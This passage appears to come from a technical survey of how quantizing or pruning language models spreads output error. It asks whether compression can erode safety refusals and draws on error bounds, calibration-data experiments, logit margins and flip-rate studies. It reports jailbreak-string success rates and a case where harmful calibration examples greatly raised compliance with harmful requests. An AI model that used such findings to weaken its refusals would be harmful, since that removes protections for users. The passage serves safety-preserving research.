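where T_j is again the part of input j that the later inputs cannot reproduce. This is why the adjustments help. An error in one weight costs nothing if later weights can fully compensate for it, and with simple rounding there is no compensation.

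Chee and colleagues proved that GPTQ is optimal among methods that correct for earlier errors using fixed multiples chosen from S. Within this class, it has the lowest average error when weights are spread evenly between grid points, and the lowest error for the worst possible weight matrix. In both cases the error is an average over calibration inputs, so the worst-case result does not cover the worst prompt a user might type.

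Their own method, QuIP, first applies random rotations to W and S. Without rotation, knowing the eigenvalues of S is not enough to prove that GPTQ beats simple rounding, because the inputs might be uncorrelated and leave nothing to compensate with. After rotation, this unfavourable case is very improbable. For a layer with n columns and b bits per weight, they show that with high probability

tr( D S Dᵀ ) is at most of order tr(S^½)² × ‖W‖² / (n² × 4^b)

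up to logarithmic factors. Each extra bit divides the limit on the squared error by four, and the limit is lower when a few directions dominate the inputs. The probability refers to the random rotations and random rounding, so the result holds for any weight matrix and any S.

The guarantee applies to a modified algorithm that keeps every weight inside a finite grid. Chee and colleagues do not use this algorithm in practice because it takes much more computation. The version they use clips values outside the grid, and they constructed an example in which clipping makes GPTQ's rounding worse than simple rounding. They report that the problem does not seem to arise with real models.

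Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Post-Training Quantization*, give explicit limits for GPTQ without rotation. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the calibration inputs, N the number of weights in a row, δ the spacing of the grid and d the error in that row. GPTQ also adds a small constant λ to the diagonal of XᵀX for numerical stability. Then

‖Xd‖ ≤ (δ/2) × √( ‖X‖² + Nλ )

This bound limits the l2 norm of the output error (the square root of the summed squares) over all calibration tokens. It is deterministic and holds for any weights and any calibration data, as long as the grid extends far enough. If all the columns of X were identical, the bound would be about √N times smaller than the corresponding bound for simple rounding, or 64 times smaller for a layer with 4,096 columns.

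In the invented layer, a grid spacing of 0.007 gives typical weight errors of about 0.002. With 262,144 calibration tokens, as Chee and colleagues used, and λ set to the usual 1% of the average squared column length of X, the root-mean-square error of an output over those tokens is at most 0.23, compared with a typical output of 1.28. This guarantee is meaningful, but the same total squared error would also allow an error of about 115 on one token and none on the others.

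Zhang and colleagues warn that an l2 bound "may look small yet fail to capture or prevent ranking flips", meaning changes in which output is largest. They also construct inputs and weights for which GPTQ's entire error falls on a single calibration token. Preserving a ranking requires a bound on the l-infinity norm, the largest error in any single entry. If no output moves by more than half the gap between neighbouring values, their order cannot change.

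They obtain such a bound by replacing nearest rounding with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the result is correct on average. A weight three-tenths of the way between two grid points, for example, rounds up with probability 0.3. Because the rounding errors are then random and average out to zero, large coincidences are improbable. With N′ outputs and m calibration tokens, all the errors in the layer are, with probability at least 1 − ε, no larger than

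δ × √( 2π × log( √2 (m + N) N′ / ε ) ) × √( largest squared column length of X + λ )

This bound covers every output on every calibration token at once, which the l2 bound does not, but it is numerically weak for large calibration sets. For the invented layer and 99% confidence, it allows a single output to change by about 46. Simple rounding moves each weight by at most 0.0035, so on any input whose 4,096 coordinates have size 1, rounding can change an output by at most 14.3. The theorem gives a larger figure because the column lengths of X grow with the number of calibration tokens, although the error on any one token need not. The theorem is mainly useful for showing how slowly the error grows with the layer's width, and for reducing the extra grid range the weights might need from order √N to order √(log N).

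For inputs outside the calibration set, Zhang and colleagues split the expected error into two parts. In the notation of the trace identity, applied to the whole layer,

tr( D S_new Dᵀ ) = tr( D S_cal Dᵀ ) + tr( D (S_new − S_cal) Dᵀ )

GPTQ controls the first part. The second depends on how well the calibration data represent the new inputs and how large the weight error is. At the usual setting of λ, the theoretical bound on GPTQ's weight error is about ten times the worst case for simple rounding, because the adjustments can move weights a long way in directions that the calibration inputs hardly use. A larger λ tightens the bound on weight error but loosens the bound on calibration error. The formula describes only the average error over new inputs.

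The same analysis covers Qronos, a more recent method that also corrects for errors from layers it has already compressed. When GPTQ compresses a later layer, the layer's inputs already differ from those in the original model, and GPTQ's bound includes the full effect of that difference. Qronos adjusts the weights to cancel much of this effect, so its bound includes only the part that the adjustments cannot cancel. The rest of the bound has the same form as GPTQ's, in both the l2 and the l-infinity versions. Like GPTQ's bound, the Qronos bound applies only to the calibration data.

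### What carries over to product quantization

The theorems for GPTQ, Qronos and QuIP concern scalar rounding, which moves each weight to a point on an evenly spaced grid. Their proofs use the fixed spacing to limit each rounding error. A learned codebook has no fixed spacing, and a group of weights may be far from every entry, so the bounds do not directly apply, even to GPTVQ, which uses GPTQ's adjustments. QuIP# has a bound for groups of weights, but its codebook is a fixed lattice.

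The trace identity and the norm bound apply to product quantization without change, because they hold for any D. The linearity theorem applies approximately when errors are small, and the BARQ theorem applies under its stated conditions. Sharma and Dobek also derive a limit on the change in token probabilities for their codebook of pairs. They offer it as motivation for their method, not as proof of how the method will rank against others.

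Measurement is therefore the best way to establish premise 1 for product quantization. Whoever makes a build can compute D exactly, estimate S from any text they choose, and get the average output error on that text. None of the results in the table gives a limit that is both small and valid for every request.

| Result | Methods covered | What it averages over | What it holds for every case of |
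|---|---|---|---|
| Trace identity | Any | Inputs; adds up squared errors over outputs | Weight error and input collection |
| Norm bound | Any | Nothing; limits the total over outputs | Input and weight error |
| BARQ, layer error (Cui and colleagues) | Learned codebooks | Inputs; adds up over outputs | Codebook that meets the three conditions |
| BARQ, loss (Cui and colleagues) | Learned codebooks | Tokens of a text | Codebook, but only to within η |
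| Linearity theorem (Malinovskii and colleagues) | Any, if weight errors are small | Tokens of a text and any random rounding | None strictly, as it is an approximation |
| Whole-model bound (Zhang) | n-bit weights | Nothing | Input within a fixed range |
| GPTQ optimality (Chee and colleagues) | Scalar rounding | Calibration inputs and, in one version, weights | Weight matrix, in the worst-case version |
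| QuIP bound (Chee and colleagues) | Scalar rounding after rotation | Calibration inputs; may fail for a few random rotations and roundings | Weight matrix and S |
| GPTQ and Qronos, l2 (Zhang and colleagues) | Scalar rounding | Calibration tokens | Weight matrix and calibration set |
| GPTQ and Qronos, l-infinity (Zhang and colleagues) | Stochastic scalar rounding | Nothing; may fail for a few random roundings | Calibration token and output |

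## How an average error can hide a large error on rare inputs

Premise 2 is that if the average error is small, the error is also small on inputs that call for refusal. The average error does limit how large the error on those inputs can be, but the limit is loose when the inputs are rare, and there is no limit for inputs that the average leaves out. Only experiments can show how close real compression errors come to the limit, and the evidence so far is mostly about methods other than product quantization.

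### How far one class of inputs can depart from the average

Suppose a class of inputs makes up a share p of the average and has a mean squared error of a, while all other inputs have a mean squared error of b. Since b cannot be negative, the overall mean e satisfies

e = p × a + (1 − p) × b ≥ p × a, so a ≤ e/p

The class reaches this limit when the error on every other input is zero.

Suppose 99.9% of inputs have a squared error of 1 and 0.1% have a squared error of 100. The mean is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099, which is the same as if every input had a squared error of 1.099, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the mean alone. The same mean is also possible with a squared error as high as 1,099 on 0.1% of inputs.

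The value of p depends on what the average covers. Refusals made up roughly 2% to 4% of replies in Reflection AI's test on real chatbot conversations. If inputs that call for refusal make up 2% of the average, their mean squared error can be at most 50 times the overall mean, so their typical error can be up to about seven times the overall typical error. But these averages usually run over tokens. If only the first token of a 500-token exchange decided whether the model refused, p would be 0.004% and the limit would be 25,000 times the mean. If the calibration text is Wikipedia or source code, p may be zero, and then the average doesn't limit the error on these inputs; the norm bound still does, but it is too loose to help.

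### Directions that the calibration data seldom uses

A calibrated method can move error onto rare inputs because it minimizes average error. In an invented example, a row has two weights. The layer receives (10, 0) on 99.9% of calibration inputs and (10, 10) on the other 0.1%. The codebook has two candidates for the row.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the two weights | (0.1, 0.1) | (0, 1) |
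| Squared weight error | 0.02 | 1 |
| Squared output error on (10, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Squared output error on (10, 10) | 4 | 100 |
| Average squared output error | 1.003 | 0.1 |

The method chooses B, whose average error is a tenth of A's, even though B is 25 times worse on the rare input. B's error on that input is 100, the largest the e/p limit allows (0.1/0.001 = 100). In the trace identity, a squared error in the second weight counts a thousandth as much as one in the first, because the calibration inputs rarely use the second direction.

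If the calibration sample contained no (10, 10) inputs, an error of any size in the second weight would add nothing to the measured error. Practical methods guard against this. GPTQ's damping constant λ adds a small penalty for weight error in every direction. At the usual setting, the penalty here would be 0.5 per unit of squared weight error, which brings the total to 1.01 for A and 0.6 for B. B's total is still lower, but a candidate that changed the second weight by 2 would have a higher total than A. The codebook method of Cui and colleagues also gives every coordinate a positive importance factor, though it can be very small.

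Mixture-of-experts models contain a real counterpart to the second weight. These models send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, so an expert that handles unusual material may receive very little calibration text. *GSQ* (2026), which introduces a method for rounding single weights, raises this concern. In its controlled test on a Qwen model at 2 bits, changing only the mix of calibration text had a meaningful effect on accuracy. The test did not measure refusals.

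### Why the concentration may not happen

The e/p bound allows a large error on rare inputs but does not show that one occurs. In the invented row, the rare input relies on a direction that ordinary inputs never use. But harmful requests mostly use ordinary words and grammar, so they probably share most of their directions with other text.

The objection is stronger for plain product quantization. The k-means procedure of Qiao and colleagues uses no inputs, so it cannot favour common ones over rare ones. In the example, k-means would choose A, because its weight error is smaller. If the weight errors behave like independent noise with variance σ², then for a layer with m outputs

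expected ‖Dx‖² = m × σ² × ‖x‖²

The expected error then depends only on the length of the input vector, so it would be larger for a harmful request than for other text only if the request produced longer vectors.

K-means makes its largest errors on groups of weights that lie far from every centroid, so its errors are not independent noise. Refusals may depend on those groups. Errors of the same size can also have different effects. Kaya found that calibration-free 4-bit rounding shifted one small model's replies to jailbreak prompts by about ten points towards refusal, while random errors of the same size caused almost no shift on average. Compressing without calibration therefore removes only one of the reasons to expect uneven damage.

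### How uneven the errors are in practice

In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether different methods damage the same texts. They compressed four open models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, to 3 and 4 bits using GPTQ, AWQ, NormalFloat and EfficientQAT. NormalFloat rounds each weight to one of a fixed set of values chosen for weights that follow a bell curve, and needs no calibration data. EfficientQAT fine-tunes the model while accounting for the rounding. They tested the models on 10,000 English web documents, each cut to 512 tokens, and measured the error on each document as the rise in its average loss per token.

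Across 50 pairs of builds, each pair made from the same model by different methods, the two builds' errors on the 10,000 documents had an average correlation of 0.82. For Qwen2.5-7B the average was 0.66. About two-thirds of the 1,000 worst documents for one build were also among the 1,000 worst for the other, compared with the tenth expected by chance.

The reported perplexities also show how concentrated the damage was. In 3-bit AWQ builds, the loss on the worst tenth of documents rose by 1.8 to 4.2 times the average rise, depending on the model. If no document improved, the rise for a tenth of the documents could be at most 10 times the average. The damage was therefore uneven but well short of the limit, at least for a class this large. The loss on a class that made up one document in a thousand could rise by a larger multiple of the average.

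Most of the error pattern evidently comes from the original model, and calibration text does not seem to be the main cause. NormalFloat uses no calibration text, yet at 4 bits its errors correlated with GPTQ's at 0.57 on the Qwen model and between 0.81 and 0.95 on the other three.

Chang and colleagues trace these large errors to the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer takes as input and adds to. Documents with small residual vectors in the original model tended to have large errors after compression. In the last layer, the correlation between residual size and error in 3-bit builds averaged −0.66 for the Qwen model and between −0.76 and −0.80 for the others. This is surprising at first, since larger inputs should amplify weight errors more.

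The explanation lies in a step called RMSNorm, which rescales the residual vector z before each block of linear layers:

h_i = γ_i × z_i / RMS(z)

RMS(z) is the root mean square of the entries of z, and γ_i is a learned factor for coordinate i. In the later layers, the coordinates with the largest values usually have very small factors. A few huge entries make a document's residual vector long, but this step therefore removes most of that length.

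In a made-up example with four coordinates and factors (0.1, 1, 1, 1), the residual vector (10, 1, 1, 1) has length 10.1 before rescaling and 0.39 after, while (2, 1, 1, 1) has length 2.6 before and 1.32 after. The shorter vector therefore gives the next layer an input more than three times as long and, by the noise formula above, a typical output error more than three times as large. In most of the later layers, Chang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.6 between the length of the rescaled vector and the error in the block's output.

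These errors build up from layer to layer. Restoring the last seven of Mistral-Nemo's 40 layers to 16 bits reduced perplexity on the worst documents only from 8.67 to 8.05, compared with 5.60 for the original model. The restored layers were still receiving inaccurate inputs from the compressed layers before them.

None of the four methods stores groups of weights in a vector codebook, as product quantization does. The proposed mechanism should still apply to product quantization, because a longer input amplifies weight errors whatever their source, but Chang and colleagues did not test this.

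Their results also suggest that quantization does not harm rare texts most. They treated a document as rare if the original Llama3-70B predicted it poorly. With 3-bit AWQ, loss rose by an average of 0.14 on these documents and 0.67 on the most predictable ones. With 3-bit GPTQ, the figures were 0.30 and 1.00. This may partly be because the model already predicts rare texts badly, so its predictions have less room to get worse. The worst-affected documents covered all 24 topics in a standard classification, and no topic accounted for more than 12% of them.

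The study measured loss on web documents, so it does not show whether errors are large or small on requests that call for refusal. Anyone with the original model could get a first indication, without compressing anything, by comparing residual sizes on harmful requests and ordinary text.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic after several kinds of scalar quantization, and found larger losses in Korean and Arabic than in English. A quantized model that passes an English safety test may therefore have lost more safety in other languages. This may be because those languages are rare in the calibration text, but safety training is also often weaker outside English, which could make those refusals easier to disrupt.

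### What changes when the calibration text changes

If calibration shifts error from the kinds of text in its sample to other text, adding harmful prompts and refusals to the sample should protect refusals. Most experiments on calibration text have measured abilities other than refusal. An early comparison, *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023), concluded that the choice of text can affect performance and recommended testing several samples. The effect is often small at 4 bits. In *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025), the best and worst of five calibration sets for a 4-bit AWQ build of Llama3-8B differed by 2.2 points on common-sense questions, 1.4 on mathematics and 1.5 on code.

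The choice of calibration text matters more under heavier compression. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) examines pruning, which sets some weights to zero instead of rounding them. At moderate levels of pruning, ordinary web text was competitive with other calibration text at preserving coding ability, but with 60% of the weights removed, models calibrated on it lost most of that ability. Scores averaged over several abilities hid such losses.

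The closest test of refusals also used pruning. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) removed half the weights of two Llama chat models with a method called Wanda. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input on the calibration data, then removes the lowest-scoring weights. A weight that matters only for rare inputs can therefore easily score low and be removed, like the second weight in the invented row.

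They calibrated on either harmful requests paired with refusals or everyday instructions with safety-related prompts removed. They then tried 100 other harmful requests, alone and with added text designed to defeat refusal. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the reply contained no standard refusal phrase.

| Model and test | Original | Calibrated on refusals | Calibrated without safety prompts |
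|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, plain requests | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama-2-7B, added strings | 9 | 13 | 24 |
| Llama-3-8B, plain requests | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B, added strings | 1 | 4 | 13 |

Calibrating on refusals made little or no difference on plain requests, where a gap of 1% to 4% on 100 prompts could easily be chance. Under attack, it prevented most of the extra failures. However, the Llama-2 model calibrated on refusals scored lower on a test of science questions, at 36% compared with 40.5% for the other pruned version. The calibration and test requests both came from AdvBench, so the benefit may be smaller for other kinds of harmful request. Removing half the weights is also a much cruder change than 4-bit quantization. Chhabra and Khalili also tested AWQ, but calibrated it on only one general collection of text.

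For scalar quantization, *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that replacing web text with 1,000 worked mathematics solutions raised scores on competition problems by about one point and barely changed the safety results. Neither sample was meant to contain refusals, so this test shows only that two harmless texts gave similar results.

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the data used by AQLM, a codebook method. They compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with each of three sets of ten examples. One set held ordinary conversations, another held harmless requests with answers written to make the model more compliant, and the third held harmful requests with harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful test requests on which each build failed. Before compression, Llama failed on 0.3% and Gemma on 9.2%.

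| Examples used | Llama-2, 4-bit | Llama-2, 8-bit | Gemma, 4-bit | Gemma, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 18.5 | 17.1 | 25.3 | 23.7 |
| Harmless requests, compliant answers | 75.5 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Harmful requests, harmful answers | 77.4 | 75.3 | 55.4 | 53.8 |

These differences are very large, but they probably have little to do with where the compression error fell. Chen and colleagues class AQLM as a method that fine-tunes the model on its data, so the model may have learned to comply from the harmful sets. The 8-bit results support this reading, because the failure rates were almost as high as at 4 bits even though an 8-bit build should have much less compression error. None of the three sets contained refusals, so the experiment cannot show whether including them would have helped.

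Two other methods change the objective, and one of them also changes the data. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses harmful prompts during quantization, but only in a separate safety term. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same 128 Wikipedia samples and improves safety scores by changing the loss, which suggests that safety depends on more than the choice of text.

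None of these experiments isolates the effect of including refusals in a codebook method's calibration data. A clean test would replace some harmless exchanges in that data with harmful requests and the original model's refusals, while keeping the method, bits per weight and amount of text the same and doing no further fine-tuning.

Plain product quantization has no calibration text to vary, but premise 2 is easier to check for it. Whoever makes a build can compare its average output error on harmful requests with its average error on ordinary text. If the error on harmful requests is much larger, premise 2 is false for that build. If the two are similar, the premise holds on average for those requests, but by the same e/p arithmetic, a smaller group among them could still have a much larger error.

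## When a small output error changes the chosen token

Premise 3 is that a small output error leaves the chosen tokens unchanged. This depends first on how layer errors combine as they propagate to the logits.

### From layer errors to logit errors

Let e_l be the length of the new error that layer l introduces, meaning the difference between the compressed and original versions of the layer when both receive the same input. ("Layer" here means a whole transformer layer, which contains several linear layers.) Suppose that the original layer k can stretch a difference between two inputs by a factor of at most K_k, its Lipschitz constant. Now replace the original layers with compressed ones, one at a time from first to last. The total change in the logits is the sum of the changes from the single replacements, and each of these passes only through the original layers that come after it. Counting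 the final matrix that produces the logits as layer L, this gives

‖logit error‖ ≤ Σ_l e_l × K_(l+1) × … × K_L

This telescoping bound holds for every input to which the constants apply, but it grows exponentially with depth. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the general limit on K_k is greater than 1: it is 1 plus the constant of the added part. With 32 layers, a constant of 1.2 for each layer and a new error of length 0.01 at each layer, the bound is 17. If the errors were unrelated to one another and no layer stretched them, their combined length would be about 0.06.

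Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* that errors in trained models grow slowly, and partly explain why. They rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers, to NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which small blocks of weights share a scale. They did the same to a copy of the model with random, untrained weights. Rounding changed both models' weights by almost the same proportion, but by the last layer the error was 5.5 times as large in the untrained model as in the trained one.

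The difference comes from how errors combine. If a layer inherits an error a and there is an error b in what it adds, then

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2 a·b

In the untrained model, a and b were nearly perpendicular, so the last term was close to zero. In the trained model, it was usually negative. Over the first 48 layers, it cancelled 50.2% of the growth that the ‖b‖² terms alone would have caused. For example, errors of (3, 0) and (−0.1, 1) have squared lengths of 9 and 1.01, but their sum has a squared length of 9.41, not 10.01. The telescoping bound must also cover errors of the same lengths that point the same way, whose sum would have a squared length of about 16.

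To test whether this cancellation matters, Chen and colleagues removed it in layers 17 to 48 by making each b perpendicular to a while keeping its length the same. The final error, relative to the length of the vector, rose by a factor of 2.9. When they reversed every b that opposed the inherited error, the final error rose by a factor of 8.4. These experiments used scalar rounding, but the model acquires this behaviour in training, so it probably also dampens errors from learned codebooks. However, the cancellation is a tendency measured on ordinary text and does not limit the error for any particular prompt.

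The remaining error rotated the vector entering the final matrix by about 12 degrees on average. That matrix weakens the effect of the rotation, especially on the tokens with the highest logits. Average accuracy on six standard tests fell by only 0.43 points, but the compressed model's top token differed from the original's at 8.3% of positions in mathematics problems, 10.7% in web text and 12.7% in Wikipedia text.

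Taken literally, premise 3 is therefore false even for a build that most users would consider very good. If one token in ten changed independently, the two models would agree on all of the first 20 tokens only 12% of the time. Many of these changes are harmless, as when "can't" becomes "cannot". Whether the model still refuses depends on the few tokens that determine whether the output is a refusal or an answer, and on the size of the margins at those tokens.

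### The margin condition

If no logit moves by more than h, no gap between two logits shrinks by more than 2h, so the top token can't change if

margin > 2h

The condition is exact in that whenever the margin is below 2h, some error within the limit reverses the order. Since h bounds the error in every logit, a margin above 2h also rules out a third token overtaking both leaders. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the same condition to find the inputs at risk in quantized search systems, and proves that a score can identify them exactly for every h only if it ranks inputs in the same order as the margin. It also stresses that these inputs could flip in the worst case, and there may be many more of them than inputs that actually flip.

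One reason for the difference is that token probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. If compression raised every logit by 5, h would be 5 but the probabilities would not change. Errors also rarely lower the top token's logit and raise the second-highest token's logit by the full h at once.

The condition guarantees the same token only under greedy decoding. In the earlier example of "I", "Here" and "To", suppose compression lowers the logit of "I" by 0.5 and raises that of "Here" by 0.5. The margin falls from 3 to 2, so a greedy decoder still chooses "I". But the probability of "Here" rises from 4.7% to 11.6%. With sampling, the reply would open with "Here" more than twice as often, even though "I" is still the most likely token.

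### Treating the error as noise

A worst-case condition says nothing about how often flips happen. A simple model treats the change in the gap between two tokens as random, with a normal distribution, a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The order flips when the change is negative and larger than the margin m, so

flip probability = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, a margin of 0.5 gives Φ(−1), or about 16%. A margin of 3 gives Φ(−6), about one in a billion.

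| Margin | Flip probability, σ = 0.5 | Flip probability, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 31% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 0.13% |

Near a tie, the two tokens are almost equally likely to be chosen under both values of σ, but at a margin of 3, doubling σ makes a flip more than a million times as likely. Predictions for wide margins are therefore very sensitive to σ, and to whether large errors are as rare as the normal distribution implies.

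Researchers have known for some years that answers with narrow margins flip most often. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) proposed counting flips as a measure of compression damage. They found that when Llama-2-70B was compressed to 4 bits, the multiple-choice answers that changed were mostly those with low margins before compression. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested the formula on reward models, which score replies so that developers can tell which of two is better. Here the margin is the difference between the two scores. They compressed eight reward models to 4 bits by several scalar methods, measured σ on half of 2,985 pairs, and predicted the flips in the other half.

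In each of the 30 reported combinations of model and method, at least 88.9% of flips had margins below 2σ. The formula overestimated the overall flip rate in all 30, typically by 20% to 45%. Accuracy barely reflected the flips. One build of a model with a billion weights changed 4.0% of its decisions, but its accuracy only moved from 88.41% to 88.38% because 60 of the changes were for the worse and 59 for the better.

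The formula did worse on what Shewale and colleagues call generative judges. These are chat models that read two replies and answer "A" or "B", so the margin is the difference between two logits. In two of six tests, the formula predicted too few flips. The largest miss was on a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, where the predicted flip rate was 23.6% and the observed rate was 37.6%. Some judges flipped at margins of three to five times σ, where the formula predicts almost no flips. These results matter for refusals because a judge's choice between "A" and "B" resembles a chat model's choice between "I" and "Here" much more than a reward model's score does.

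A test on token choices went better. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examines two diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a reply at once instead of writing from left to right. Across about 100,000 token choices for each model, the normal curve differed from the observed flip rates by an average of 0.1 percentage points for one model and 0.8 for the other. Among choices with a margin below 0.1, 47% and 51% flipped, close to the 50% that the formula predicts. But the paper fitted σ to the same flips it used to test the curve, which is easier than predicting new ones. An average error of 0.1 points could also hide a large relative error where flips are very rare.

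The best direct evidence on confident choices comes from *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026), which studied two decision models that choose among named options. Questions on which the smaller model's top probability was below 0.7 made up 16.3% of the set but accounted for 86% to 100% of the flips, depending on the build. A few confident decisions also flipped at 4 bits. Among questions that the models had answered with at least 90% confidence, the NVFP4 builds flipped 11 of 18,125 for the smaller model (about one in 1,600) and 28 of 19,233 for the larger one (about one in 700). Neither 8-bit build of the larger model flipped any decisions made with that much confidence. Confidence evidently makes flips rare but does not rule them out.

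If many refusals had similar margins, the formula would also predict a sudden failure, because a modest increase in compression could make most of them fragile at once. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), which studies compression of a model's stored working memory instead of its weights, reports that flip probabilities stay under 5% while σ is well below the margins and exceed 25% once the margins are below 0.67σ.

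### Whether compression shrinks margins

The noise model assumes that compression narrows a margin as often as it widens it. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose instead that low-bit quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, describe their account as a straight line,

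new margin = c × (old margin) + b, plus noise

with c usually below one across 16 models.

Shrinkage alone never changes the chosen token, because multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign. But it makes noise more likely to flip the choice, and it reduces the widest margins the most. With c = 0.8 and b = 0, a margin of 0.5 falls to 0.4 and a margin of 3 falls to 2.4. If σ is 0.5, the flip probability for the narrow margin rises only from 16% to 21%. For the wide margin it is still only about one in 1.3 million, but that is 800 times what it was without shrinkage. A negative offset b reduces every margin by the same amount, so it matters most near a tie. Shrinkage is therefore the greater concern if refusals have wide margins.

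The evidence is mixed. Khan and Tiwari tested the straight-line account on a model of 421 million weights that chooses among named options. They found c between 0.95 and 1.01 after rounding, so the margins moved by an offset and hardly shrank. Their line predicted the flip rate on new questions to within 1.1 points. In *HiFA4* (2026), by contrast, direct 4-bit arithmetic in a model's attention step shifted the whole distribution of margins down, even on questions that every version answered correctly. That method compresses the calculations, not the stored weights. Shewale and colleagues also found that margins contracted in some of their builds, but accounting for this didn't improve their predictions of flips.

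Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined positions where the margin between the top two tokens was narrow. Across 372 altered models, the median share of changes that reduced the margin was 50.4%. This is evidence against a general negative offset in language models, but not against proportional shrinkage, because reducing a very narrow margin to 80% of its size barely changes it. Most flips come from narrow margins, so a model that predicts flips can fit well overall while badly underestimating the risk that wide margins flip.

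Unlike random noise, the errors could also favour some tokens over others. Kaya found that rounding changed one model's refusals far more than random errors of the same size did, which suggests that this can happen.

### KL divergence and total variation

People who compress models seldom report margins. They are more likely to report how far the compressed model's next-token probabilities q are from the original's probabilities p. At a single position, the two usual measures are

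KL = Σ_v p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

TV = ½ Σ_v | p(v) − q(v) |

where v runs over the vocabulary. KL divergence is the average amount by which the compressed model's log-probability falls short of the original's, for tokens that the original would produce. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. In the example where the margin fell from 3 to 2, total variation is 0.078, because "I" lost 7.8 percentage points to the other two tokens, and KL divergence is 0.032 nats. Reports normally average these figures over all the positions in a text.

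KL divergence connects the codebook theory to the model's output. Sharma and Dobek derive a limit on it for their codebook of rotated pairs in four steps:

1. The rotation preserves lengths, so it adds no error of its own.
2. The distortion of the codebook for pairs then gives the weight error.
3. The trace identity converts weight error into average layer output error.
4. For small changes Δz in the logits, KL is approximately half the variance of Δz, with each token weighted by its probability p.

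The limit on average output error rises in proportion to the codebook's distortion, by a factor that depends on the model. The last step of its derivation relies on a small-error approximation.

Sharma and Dobek found that KL divergence and the rise in perplexity put 37 combinations of model and method in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This supports using KL as a measure of general quality. However, both quantities are measured on the finished build, so the correlation doesn't test the link from codebook distortion to KL. Among codebook methods on Llama-2-7B, they reported a mean KL of 0.134 nats for a 2-bit AQLM build. QTIP, a related method that also rotates the weights, had a mean KL of 0.120 nats at 2 bits and 0.010 at 4 bits.

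### Converting divergence into flips

To find out how many flips correspond to such numbers, Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The nine kinds of alteration included simple rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, several ways of pruning, the removal of whole layers and random noise. Each copy and its original predicted every token from the same preceding text, and Felicio compared their probabilities and top tokens at each position.

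The flip rate was nearly equal to the mean total variation. Their ratio had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A mean total variation of 0.10 thus corresponds to a different top token at roughly one position in ten.

The ratio is not 1 by definition, but a simplified case shows why it comes out close. Suppose that only two tokens compete at each position, that ρ is the density of margins near zero, and that compression changes each margin by a small random amount Δ. A flip needs a change in the right direction that is larger than the margin, so the flip rate is ρ × E|Δ| / 2. For total variation, a change Δ at margin g moves |Δ| × s(g) of the probability, where

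s(g) = e^g / (1 + e^g)²

This is ¼ at a tie and falls towards zero as the margin grows. Its integral over all margins from zero upwards is exactly ½, so if margins are evenly spread, the mean total variation is also ρ × E|Δ| / 2. In real text, wide margins are less common than an even spread implies, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability. These two effects nearly offset each other.

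KL divergence is harder to convert into a number of flips. If the logit errors have size ε, changes in the margin are proportional to ε, but KL is proportional to ε². Flips therefore grow roughly as the square root of KL, so halving them requires reducing KL to about a quarter. Felicio saw this in models trained to tolerate rounding. Compared with ordinary rounding, KL was 29% to 57% as large, but there were 55% to 77% as many flips.

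Averaging complicates the conversion because reports give the mean KL, and its square root is not the average of the tokens' square roots. If 100 tokens each have a KL of 0.01, the average square root is 0.1. If one token has a KL of 1 and the other 99 have none, the mean KL is still 0.01 but the average square root is 0.01, so the same reported KL goes with about a tenth as many flips. Felicio found that flips per unit of √KL varied fourfold across models and kinds of text. This rate was lowest on mathematics problems, where the model is nearly certain of most tokens and a few account for most of the divergence. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports a similar concentration, with a correlation of 0.92 between the original model's uncertainty about a token and the KL at that position.

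Comparing KL across different texts can mislead. The Qwen3-32B build that Chen, Beyer and colleagues tested had a lower KL on web text than on mathematics (0.045 against 0.079), but it changed more of the top tokens on web text (10.7% against 8.3%). Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. Across different models and texts, the copy with more flips had the lower KL in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%. When the model and text were the same, the copy with more flips had the lower KL in only 0.2% of pairs, so KL is a sound way to rank builds of one model on one text.

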